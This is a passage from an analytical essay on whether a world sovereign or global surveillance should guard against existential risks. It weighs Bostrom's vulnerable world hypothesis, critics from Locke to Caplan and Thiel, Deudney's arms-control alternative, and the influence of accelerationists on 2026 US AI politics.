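He considers several milder remedies. Most governments try to keep deterrence stable through arms control and by stopping more countries from getting the bomb. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that more nuclear-armed states would make the world safer, because each would be too frightened to fight. Both approaches rely on fear preventing war every time, and even a small yearly chance of failure adds up over the centuries. Other scholars hope that people will come to see nuclear weapons as barbaric, as they did slavery, but people could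 later change their minds. Others want the United States to gain a decisive lead over its rivals. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* argues that cheap decoys can defeat missile defences, and that no president could be sure a first strike had destroyed every enemy weapon.

Craig's solution is a state in the sociologist Max Weber's sense, with a monopoly of force that its subjects accept as legitimate. It would own every nuclear weapon and stop anyone else from building one. Nuclear weapons are small and easy to hide, and even a few would let a country defy a weaker world body. As an example of such weakness, the 2008 essay cites the European Union, which could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war. For similar reasons, Craig rejects Daniel Deudney's proposal for a looser world federation. Craig thinks the United States would dominate it and Russia and China would refuse to join.

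Craig calls the fear of an inescapable global tyranny "perfectly justifiable", but thinks it better to look for ways to prevent tyranny than to back a weaker order that cannot work. He does not say what those ways are. A world state would also be hard to establish, because the fear of cheating that makes it seem necessary also gives each country a reason to keep its weapons. He proposes a compromise among the great powers, driven by their common danger, but they failed to reach one in 1946, when only one of them had the bomb. He also sets a very high standard by seeking to end the threat of nuclear war permanently and reliably. People who would settle for a much lower risk over the next century could reasonably prefer smaller arsenals and better safeguards.

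### The urn of inventions

Craig's world state would mainly have to control a handful of nuclear-armed governments. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what would happen if almost anyone could cause as much destruction as those governments can. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one by luck rather than care, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it has been discovered.

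Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard would not have been able to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. The government might ban nuclear physics, but some of the banned physicists would work out the reason, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, a few cities are destroyed, and the authorities then confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, reward informers and execute offenders on the spot. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another bomb.

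On the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly condemns what they are doing.
2. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when they think their vital security is at stake.
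3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from that, so it need not be an existential catastrophe. He sets the threshold this low because he expects even people who distrust surveillance to accept more of it if nothing else would prevent such disasters. His argument therefore does not depend on the astronomical numbers of future lives he uses elsewhere.

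He also describes dangers other than easy mass destruction. In "safe first strike", whichever nuclear power attacks first survives. In "worse global warming", ordinary emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment accidentally converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

| Scenario | Who causes the devastation | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
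| Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | States that gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Many people, each doing slight harm for ordinary reasons | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| Surprising strangelets | Scientists who think the experiment is safe | More caution by everyone able to run it |

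### Why milder measures fall short

Stopping all technological development would prevent new black balls, but Bostrom considers this unrealistic and thinks the resulting permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bombs easier to build. Such measures delay the danger, but they cannot help for long if attack remains easier than defence.

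Changing people's motives would do little to protect against easy mass destruction. He estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker or thousands. Suppose the number required could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving the supply of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which would change the outcome in 5% to 10% of cases.

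Self-interest is also hard to overcome. If a harmful technology saved each user perhaps less than 1% of their income, half the world might adopt it. Even if people became altruistic enough to resist savings of up to 2%, that would help only with technologies whose savings fell between the old limit and 2%.

Deterrence fails against people who do not care what happens to them, even if the police are certain to catch them afterwards. Censorship cannot stop other scientists from making the same discovery, and controls on materials are useless when the ingredients are already widely available. Screening the staff of certain laboratories could help, but only while using the technology still requires expertise.

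### The High-tech Panopticon

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" and gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software examines the recordings and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, send a drone or call the police. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and people watch the officers for abuse.

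He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself at that price by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime. The $140 is a condition in his argument, not an estimate of the current cost.

The policing would have to cover every country. If a single use of a new pathogen could kill billions, one state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. Global governance would have to compel that state to comply, so the two remedies together amount to a case for a world sovereign. Under the hypothesis, either powerful international institutions or one dominant superpower could play this role.

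Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. Decades of fear during the Cold War produced only limited nuclear disarmament, and a blogger who explained how to misuse a laboratory's new result might leave the authorities only hours or days to respond. Governments might therefore have to build the surveillance system in advance and keep it on standby. He admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry its own risk, and suggests requiring the consent of several independent bodies to operate it. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis.

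### What Bostrom claims, and whether critics misread him

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says it gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, roughly in proportion to how likely it is to be true, but he does not judge whether they would be desirable overall. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, enforce an intolerant majority's views and make people afraid to say anything unusual, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might end political progress.

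He also limits the powers that the hypothesis supports. The police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, and the world authority would need to settle only disputes that could otherwise devastate civilization. He suggests starting with partial measures, such as tracking biotechnology equipment and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff. These limits concern how governments should use the system, but the cameras around everyone's necks would be able to record political meetings as well as bomb-making.

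*Democratising Risk* cited Bostrom's paper as an argument that the world needs extreme surveillance and policing. Defenders replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that Bostrom asks only what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and openly discusses the dangers. Critics answered that the paper should be judged by how readers take it. Bostrom published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications at the top, and then promoted the ideas in a popular article and interviews. One reader thought such work should either be presented as speculative philosophy or deal properly with the history of totalitarian surveillance.

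Bostrom's defenders are right about what he claims, and critics who leave out his conditions misstate his view. But the critics have a point about emphasis. By his own account, he says "almost nothing" about the potential downsides, and he gives the dangers he lists far less space than the disasters and the remedies. An official who read only the box would learn that a general defence requires worldwide surveillance, but not that Bostrom leaves the overall verdict open.

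### How many innocent people would the police stop?

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Among 8 billion people, one in a million is 8,000 attackers. Suppose a surveillance system flags 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. Because attackers are so rare, it would flag 7,920 of them and about 8 million innocent people, or roughly 1,000 for every attacker.

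Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The system in this example produces a thousand false alarms for every real plotter, so it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to about 0.01% to meet that ratio.

The two figures measure different things, however, because a human reviews each alarm in the Panopticon before anyone is imprisoned. If reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent people and recognized 99% of the attackers flagged by the software, the police would hold about 80,000 innocent people and 7,841 attackers, or about ten innocent people for each attacker. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the software's, but a chemist whose legitimate work looked suspicious to the software might well look suspicious to a reviewer too. The result also depends on the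 period the error rate covers. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% a year would mean about 22,000 needless investigations a day, while 0.1% a day would mean 8 million.

The attackers who escape are a worse problem. The software alone would miss 80, and adding the reviewers would raise that to 159. If each attacker could destroy a city, the world would lose scores of cities, and if each could release a sufficiently deadly pathogen, a single missed attacker could kill billions. To have a 90% chance of stopping all 8,000, the system would need about a 99.999% chance of catching each one. The police could catch more attackers by treating weaker signs as suspicious, but they would stop even more innocent people.

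## The case against a world sovereign

Hobbes thought people should hand over their power to a ruler strong enough to frighten them all. Most critics of a world sovereign accept that people need protection from one another, but they ask what would protect people from the sovereign.

### Locke and Kant on unchecked power

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people set up governments because they need an impartial judge, since otherwise everyone has to judge their own quarrels. But subjects have no judge to appeal to against an absolute ruler, so they and the ruler remain in the state of nature with each other, and the ruler now has an army. Locke compared people who accept such a ruler to people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but think it safe to be "devoured by lions".

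Locke objected to unchecked power rather than to government, so his argument does not rule out a world legislature bound by its own laws. But keeping it bound would be difficult. A national government that defies its courts risks a rebellion at home, which foreign states might shelter or arm. Craig's world state would own every nuclear weapon and have no foreign states to fear. With the surveillance that Bostrom describes, it could also watch people planning a rebellion.

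In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that states that followed reason would submit to common laws backed by force, as individuals have done, and eventually form a world republic. Since states do not want this, he settled for a growing league of free republics that would keep the peace without ruling its members. He admitted that war would remain a constant danger.

Kant preferred separate states, despite the risk of war between them, to one power absorbing the others. He thought laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism", destroy the seeds of goodness in people and finally collapse into anarchy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he condemned a world monarchy because, unlike a republic, it would undermine the freedom and equality of individuals.

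Several later thinkers shared his fear. Rawls expected a world government to be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife. Niebuhr was interested in a world state but worried that it would need authoritarian methods to hold together people who felt little in common. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, doubted that a world state could accommodate the present range of cultures and religions, some of which survive only by keeping apart.

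Kant's prediction of collapse made more sense when orders took months to cross an empire. Modern communications make distant provinces easier to govern and to oppress. If a world state did collapse into civil war, the factions would fight over the weapons it had collected.

### Why totalitarian states fall

The economist Bryan Caplan fears that a despotic world government would last. He outlined his reasons on the website Econlib in 2005 and developed them in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom edited with Milan Ćirković. Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes of the 20th century were short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death and lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether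 such regimes are bound to be brief or the world was lucky.

His answer depends on succession. A totalitarian regime lasts only if each new set of leaders is as committed as the one before. While free countries exist, the regime has to expose its future leaders to the outside world to keep up. What they see there tends to demoralize them, and eventually a reformer may reach the top. If the regime shut out foreign influence, it would fall dangerously behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without that risk.

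*Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists war, resistance and failed succession as what usually brings down a totalitarian state. A world state would face no foreign wars, and technology might help it deal with resistance and succession. In *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, Caplan quotes his chapter's suggestion that a regime could defend itself with genetic testing, because political orientation is partly inherited.

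The historical evidence for Caplan's theory comes from only a few regimes, and North Korea fits it imperfectly. One family has ruled the country for three generations beside a free and much richer South Korea. North Korea has fallen far behind, as Caplan would predict, but the regime has survived with the help of nuclear weapons and Chinese support. Free rivals may therefore make totalitarian rule less stable without making its fall certain.

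Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. The figure was his overall judgement, and he admitted that it involved guesswork. Spread evenly over ten centuries, it comes to about 0.5% per century, far below Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risk this century.

However, Caplan's 5% covers futures in which the world never unites as well as those in which it does. If the chance of any world government in that period is 20%, for instance, his figure implies a 25% chance of lasting totalitarianism if one forms. The second figure is more relevant to deciding whether to create a world sovereign, but it also depends on a guess about how likely a world government is.

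On Econlib, Caplan repeated his warning that people who want the world to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat". He thinks the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated", since few problems were as intolerable as people believed at the time. But he also wrote that nuclear war was the only danger in the book that gave him pause. Someone who thinks AI or engineered pandemics are much more dangerous than Caplan did in 2008 could accept his account of totalitarianism and still reach the opposite conclusion about unification.

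A totalitarian world state might also be bad at preventing catastrophes. According to a review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the chapter on totalitarianism claims that such regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously. If so, a sovereign that turned totalitarian could enforce a ban on a known pathogen but might miss a danger that only its critics had noticed.

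### Nowhere else to go

In an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the American law professor Ilya Somin opposes world government, even one that stayed democratic, because people would be unable to leave it. He favours migration because he thinks people need that ability. He supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and he regards nationalism as one of the greatest evils of the modern world.

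A family that moves abroad gets the government it chose, so it has a strong reason to choose carefully, unlike a voter, whose single vote hardly ever matters. Governments also compete for workers and businesses, and they can learn from each other's successes. Somin notes that the example of the West helped bring down communism in Eastern Europe. A world government would have no rivals to learn from, and its voters would have to judge policies for continents they knew little about.

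Many people already have few places to move because other countries will not admit them. Somin concedes that a world government might make moving easier by opening the borders between its regions. People could then choose among different taxes or schools, if it left those to local governments, but they could not move to escape its security laws. Advocates of preventive policing could not easily exempt a country from those laws, since someone building a weapon could also hide wherever people could escape monitoring.

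Somin worries most that a democratic world government would turn into a dictatorship. He supposes that the chance is only 1% a year and says that this adds up to 37% over a century, but 37% is the chance that democracy survives the century (0.99^100). The chance of dictatorship is 63%, so his argument is stronger than he realized. A small, constant risk of extinction accumulates over long periods in the same way.

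Separate states offer some protection against permanent dictatorship. Suppose that ten democracies each have a 1% chance per year of becoming a dictatorship and never recovering. Each then has about a 63% chance of falling within a century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten fall in that time is about 1% (0.63^10). Their fates would not be fully independent, because a depression or a war can bring down several democracies at once. But any remaining democracies could shelter refugees, who would have no other state to flee to if a world state became a dictatorship.

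Constitutional limits on a world government might help, but Somin points out that central governments in federations such as the United States, Canada and Australia have tended to gain power, especially in crises. He also thinks a world monopoly on nuclear weapons would remove the deterrence that now restrains their use. A tyrannical world government might destroy a rebellious city as a warning to others. Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used weapons of mass destruction against opponents at home, even though they risked foreign intervention.

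### Thiel and the fear of Armageddon

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance-software company Palantir, has a theory about how a world state could gain power, which he presents in both religious and secular terms. In a 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist of Christian prophecy as a person, a type or a system that aspires to dominate the world. He discussed two works of fiction from the early 20th century, by Vladimir Solovyov and Robert Hugh Benson, in which such a figure becomes ruler of the world. Thiel thinks neither gives a convincing reason why people submit.

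Thiel thinks the atomic bomb supplied the missing reason for people to accept the Antichrist's rule. The Antichrist would come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and promising "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. In secular terms, people frightened enough of nuclear war, pandemics or AI will accept a surveillance state they would otherwise reject. Thiel says that stopping dangerous AI might mean monitoring every keystroke everywhere. He compares the result to an East Germany that no one could escape, ruled by a power with "no outside left" to check it.

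Thiel objects to the old slogan "one world or none" because it makes a world state look like the only alternative to destruction. He thinks "Antichrist or Armageddon" describes the same choice but makes both options sound terrible, which encourages people to look for a third. His third option is limited globalization, in which countries keep trading but people sceptical of free trade negotiate their treaties.

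He says people should worry about both dangers, but far more about the world state, because "no one's worried about it". His evidence is that people talk freely about Armageddon, while anyone who mentions the Antichrist sounds as if they come from another planet. This shows little more than that the word "Antichrist" is unpopular. Philosophers have been warning against a world state since Kant, and Ord counts a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. The danger may also get little attention because no world state is likely soon.

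The late 1940s were a fair test of Thiel's theory. Despite widespread fear of the bomb and the scientists' campaign for world government, the great powers kept their sovereignty and built more bombs. Fear of destruction evidently isn't enough to unite rival states, although it might make people accept much more powerful governments at home.

Thiel returned to the subject in a 2025 lecture series. According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he counted Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg among the "legionnaires of the Antichrist", who he said want a world government to stop science. That misrepresents Bostrom, who considers permanent technological stagnation an existential catastrophe. Thiel also described tax treaties, financial surveillance and economic sanctions as parts of an "Antichrist-like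 system" that already exists.

Some critics distrust Thiel's warnings because of his ties to Palantir. The columnist Ross Douthat suggested to him that the Antichrist could use the company's technology. The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* argues that Thiel's picture of a figure obsessed with apocalypse, control and surveillance describes Thiel himself, and points to Palantir's surveillance work for the Trump administration. A man who profits from surveillance can still be right about world government, but the criticism exposes a weakness in his account. If national governments can buy the tools of mass surveillance from private companies, much of what a police state needs could be in place before anyone proposes a world state.

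Robert Fuller, a historian of American beliefs about the Antichrist, told The New Republic that the concept of the Antichrist encourages a "crisis mentality", in which people feel justified in doing whatever is necessary to defeat a satanic enemy. This is a better objection, because it applies Thiel's own theory to his rhetoric. Thiel argues that fear of Armageddon can make people give up their liberties, but fear of the Antichrist can also make them persecute anyone they think is serving him.

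### Restraint without a ruler

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has worked out a third option in much more detail than Thiel. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, he recalls that the early advocates of a nuclear world state all knew it might become a despotism. They proposed many checks and balances, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. To avoid the problem, Deudney would have countries bind one another through successively deeper arms control instead of creating a world state. Their union would be meant to avoid both hierarchy and anarchy.

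Under the union Deudney proposes, nobody, including the union itself, could possess a deployed nuclear weapon, and members could withdraw. Realists often picture states as billiard balls that knock against each other. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have turned the balls into eggs, which a collision would destroy, and that eggs need a carton to keep them apart rather than one bigger ball.

The plan centres on nuclear material. No one can make a bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the world's entire supply would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium. The material also gives off radiation that inspectors can detect. States would first list everything they have, stop making plutonium and enrich less uranium. They would later dismantle their weapons but keep the means to rebuild them at isolated, heavily defended sites that the other members could monitor. Deudney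 calls this lengthening the fuse, because a leader who decided on nuclear war would first have to reassemble the weapons.

Other measures would slow the invention of new weapons. States would conduct their weapons tests jointly or publish the results, and would open their laboratories to one another, as Bohr proposed in 1950. The model is the Antarctic Treaty, which combines disarmament with open science and visits at short notice.

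Deudney would also require several authorities to agree before nuclear weapons could be used, rather than leaving the decision to any single leader. Each country would write similar limits into its own constitution, and courts could try leaders personally for breaking the rules. Leaders would swear oaths to the union and might occasionally hold a ceremony to watch a nuclear explosion from as close as was minimally safe, so that they did not forget what the weapons do.

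Craig objects that such restraint fails without an enforcer. States might keep the rules only while it suited them, and a country that hid a few bombs could defy a union that had none. Deudney's rebuilding sites partly address this problem, because the cheat would know that the others could rearm, but it could threaten their cities until they did. In a crisis, each state might also rush to rebuild its weapons for fear that the others had already started, the same fear that Hobbes saw driving people into conflict. If a powerful country refused to hand its leader over to Deudney's courts, it is hard to imagine who would make the arrest.

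Both sides can cite the history of arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union made large cuts in their arsenals by treaty, with no enforcer above them. Since about 2000, much of that system has broken down. Deudney blames the states for failing to maintain it, and notes that the United States withdrew from several landmark treaties. Craig could reply that the problem with treaties is that states are free to withdraw from them.

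Deudney's plan would probably make nuclear war less likely without ruling it out, so it falls short of the permanent safety Craig wants. But it would require less of governments. A country that will not let its rivals inspect its laboratories is unlikely to hand all its nuclear weapons to a government it shares with them. Jean-Jacques Rousseau made a similar point about a plan to unite 18th-century Europe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought only a revolution could establish such a federation, and that the revolution might immediately do more harm than the federation would prevent for ages.

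### Dangers that leave no room for a holdout

Defenders of a world sovereign can answer their critics best when the danger does not depend on rare materials. Inspectors cannot count a pathogen that someone could make with common laboratory equipment the way they count plutonium. One country that refused to monitor its people could then endanger all the others, as Bostrom argued.

This reply exposes a gap in Somin's alternative, cooperation among the major powers. He cites the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which greatly reduced the pollution that damages the ozone layer, and argues that a few large powers can solve such problems because each knows the agreement will collapse without it. That works when the harm depends on the total amount of pollution, since a few small holdouts make little difference, but not when a single failure is enough to cause the harm. If each of 193 countries had a 99.9%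 chance of preventing the release of a deadly pathogen, the chance that all of them succeeded would be only 82%. Somin admits that world government might be the only solution to some grave danger.

The need for every country to comply does not show that the world needs a single ruler. Several great powers could jointly compel a small holdout to follow one narrow rule while remaining independent of each other. They could not safely compel a nuclear-armed great power, but the founders of a world state would face the same problem, because they would have to bring that country in too. A world government would not automatically comply with its own rules, either. It would need honest and competent police in all 193 of today's countries, and a single corrupt official could let an attacker through.

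If the danger is real and a single refuge outside the sovereign's control could ruin everyone, having nowhere to escape to is no longer a decisive objection, and becomes a harm to weigh against the lives saved. Walzer's fear for distinct cultures is also less serious if the sovereign deals only with catastrophic threats. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who thinks a world state is inevitable, argues that it could leave culture, the economy and local politics alone, and might even let countries keep their armies.

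Locke's and Caplan's objections are harder to answer because they concern what would keep the sovereign within such limits. National armies strong enough to resist a tyrannical sovereign would also be strong enough to protect a holdout. If the sovereign disarmed them, it could deal with every holdout, but its subjects would depend on the sovereign's own courts and officials to restrain it. Kant's fear of collapse also still applies, since by the time the sovereign fell, people might have lost any other means of controlling dangerous technology.

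The balance between these dangers depends heavily on how stable a free world government would be. Suppose it would remove a 10% risk of extinction this century, and that one in five world dictatorships would become permanent. If the government had a 1% chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, creating it would carry a 13% risk of permanent tyranny over the century. At 0.1% a year, the risk would be about 2%. There has never been a world government, so there is no record from which to estimate the rate.

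## Dynamists and accelerationists against minimizing risk

Even a world sovereign that never abused its power would have to decide which inventions were too dangerous to allow. Some critics of the security-first view doubt that any authority could know enough to decide well. They fall into two camps, dynamists and accelerationists, which often quote the same authors. Dynamists want rules that let a society experiment and correct its mistakes. Accelerationists want technology to advance faster, because they think its growth is either good in itself or unstoppable. A dynamist could therefore accept slow progress if people freely chose it, while an accelerationist could welcome a state-run crash programme that left no room for rivals.

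### Safety through trial and error

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no planner could collect the knowledge an economy needs, because millions of people each hold a small part of it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers, who each know what could replace tin in their own products, use less of it without having to know why the price rose. Kiesling (2024), in *Progress and Its Enemies*, applies the argument to invention. Knowledge of what people need and what a technology could do is just as dispersed, so she thinks decisions about technology should also be dispersed.

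Prices are less useful as warnings of catastrophe. A manufacturer pays for the tin it uses, but a laboratory that takes a small chance of starting a pandemic does not pay for the deaths it might cause. Hayek acknowledged in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that prices do not reflect some harms, such as factory smoke, and that governments then need a substitute for the market.

Popper favoured piecemeal reform partly because it makes mistakes easier to find. A government that changes one thing at a time can see what the change did and reverse it. If it remakes a whole society at once, nobody can tell which measure caused which result, and too many officials have a reason to deny failure.

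The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky extended this reasoning to physical danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that people discover what is safe by trying things, so a rule against anything not yet proved harmless also blocks the trials that would make life safer. Running, for example, makes a heart attack more likely during the run but less likely overall. He distinguished anticipation, the attempt to prevent particular dangers, from resilience, the ability to recover from whatever happens. He thought anticipation works well against dangers people understand, but that societies should rely mainly on resilience, which grows with wealth and knowledge, because most future dangers will be surprises.

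The physicist David Deutsch argued in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all evils are due to a lack of knowledge. He reasons that people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow if they know how. On this view, a plague kills because nobody has yet worked out how to stop it, and the safest society is the one that learns fastest. But people may not solve a solvable problem in time, and Deutsch does not promise that they will. Progress may also give someone the knowledge to start a plague. Deutsch answers that open societies can learn faster than their enemies.

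The journalist Virginia Postrel named this outlook in *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998). She contrasted dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, which prizes stability and control. Kiesling explains that stasists are either reactionaries, who want to return to an idealized past, or technocrats, who may be happy with economic growth as long as experts can predict and manage it.

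### Antidotes in the urn

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, applied these ideas to Bostrom's urn of inventions in 2022. He argued purely in terms of existential risk, since he expected people who worry about it to dismiss any appeal to the other benefits of liberty. His central point was that one invention can change how dangerous another is. Cheap vaccines, better masks or engineered immunity, for example, could all make a home-made pathogen much less dangerous. If every black ball has such an antidote, he argued, it is better for many people to draw from the urn at once, because the antidote is then more likely to arrive before or with the danger.

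The gain from drawing more balls at once may be small. Suppose 100 inventions, one of them a black ball and another its antidote, arrive in random order. The black ball comes before the antidote half the time if the inventions arrive singly, and about 45% of the time if they arrive ten at a time. With ten such pairs arriving singly, the chance that every antidote comes before its black ball is about one in a thousand. Tabarrok's case therefore depends heavily on people surviving for a while without the antidote, so that faster progress can shorten the wait. An attacker also needs to use a pathogen only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people. Tabarrok replies that an antidote counts only if it is cheap and powerful enough to work in practice, but this requirement makes it less likely that every danger has one.

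He also considers an urn that holds only extinction and its antidote. Drawing both in turn gives a 50% chance of an endless future, which he values above a long but finite stagnation. This risks everyone's life at even odds, and he justifies it with the same kind of calculation with astronomical numbers that others have used to justify coercion.

Tabarrok's argument about governments is stronger. A global surveillance state would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would have reason to crush dissent and suppress inventions that might help its opponents. It would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI for itself, and might search for other technologies capable of destroying civilization. Tabarrok doubts that such a state would serve humanity's interests, given that governments today subsidize fossil fuels and wasteful farming. Its bans might also stop the wrong people. For example, a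 ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies that want cheaper reactor fuel, but North Korea could ignore it. (The ban might still leave North Korea with fewer foreign experts and suppliers to learn from.) Tabarrok still accepts that modest international policing of specific dangers, such as nuclear weapons, could reduce risk.

### What accelerationists want

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He believes that technology is the only lasting source of growth and can solve any material problem. In his view, markets and invention together form a "techno-capital machine" that should spiral upward forever. He says that a demoralization campaign "against technology and against life" has run for sixty years under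 various names, including "existential risk". He borrows Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge, and names Hayek, Postrel and Deutsch among the patron saints of his movement.

Andreessen's main moral argument is that AI could save people from disease, car crashes and pandemics, so slowing it down causes deaths. He calls letting those people die "a form of murder". That standard would presumably apply to a company that releases a lethal system too early as well as to a regulator that delays a cure. Delay does harm people, but his argument assumes that AI will save more people than it kills, which his opponents dispute.

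His best example is nuclear power. Countries that gave up reactors burned more coal, and coal smoke kills far more people per unit of energy than nuclear power does. He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm justifies restrictions before there is proof. The principle came mainly from West German environmental policy and was not invented to stop nuclear power, as he claims, but his example does show that caution can cause deaths.

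Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a more radical movement, and its name mocks effective altruism. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, someone using the name Beff Jezos announced it on Twitter in May 2022. Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* identifies him as Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded a computing company.

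In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue from physics that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy, or disorder. They see life, intelligence and capitalism as successive results of this tendency, which they call the "will of the universe", and think people should help it along. They feel no special loyalty to biological life and expect intelligence to spread to the stars in other forms.

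Even if this account of physics is correct, nothing follows about what people should want. Doctors treat cancer even though it also follows physical laws. If the outcome were inevitable, a movement to bring it about would be unnecessary.

Jezos and bayeslord also make a dynamist argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics. They argue that a society adapts better if it keeps trying different things, because central controllers work with crude models and incomplete information, and corruption at the top spreads downwards. In support, they cite the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. But natural selection works because the unfit die out while others multiply. Humanity has only one civilization, so if an experiment destroyed it, there would be no others to carry on.

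### Accelerationism in American politics

Accelerationists have had considerable influence on the Trump administration. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, describes how David Sacks, an investor who was White House AI adviser for the first year of Trump's term, built a policy around speed and deregulation that treated China, rather than catastrophe, as the main threat. Andreessen sits on the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House into considering reviews of advanced models before their release. Trump then weakened a plan for 90-day reviews after Sacks and industry leaders objected that this was far too long.

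*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) calls Trump "an AI accelerationist from the start". In September Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Hayek would have found this reliance on one leader as alarming as any regulator. Trump's campaign against these fears has not obviously persuaded the public. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

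Money from technology investors has bought less influence over elections. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes Leading the Future, a network of political funds that started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. In a Democratic primary, the network spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law. He lost, but to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety. The most the network spent on a competitive race in the November 2026 midterms was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate, who lost.

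Leading the Future's opponents also had money. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, cites the Transformer campaign finance tracker, which counted $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused funds, only $27.9 million of it from Leading the Future's side. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency funds spent on competitive races backed losing candidates.

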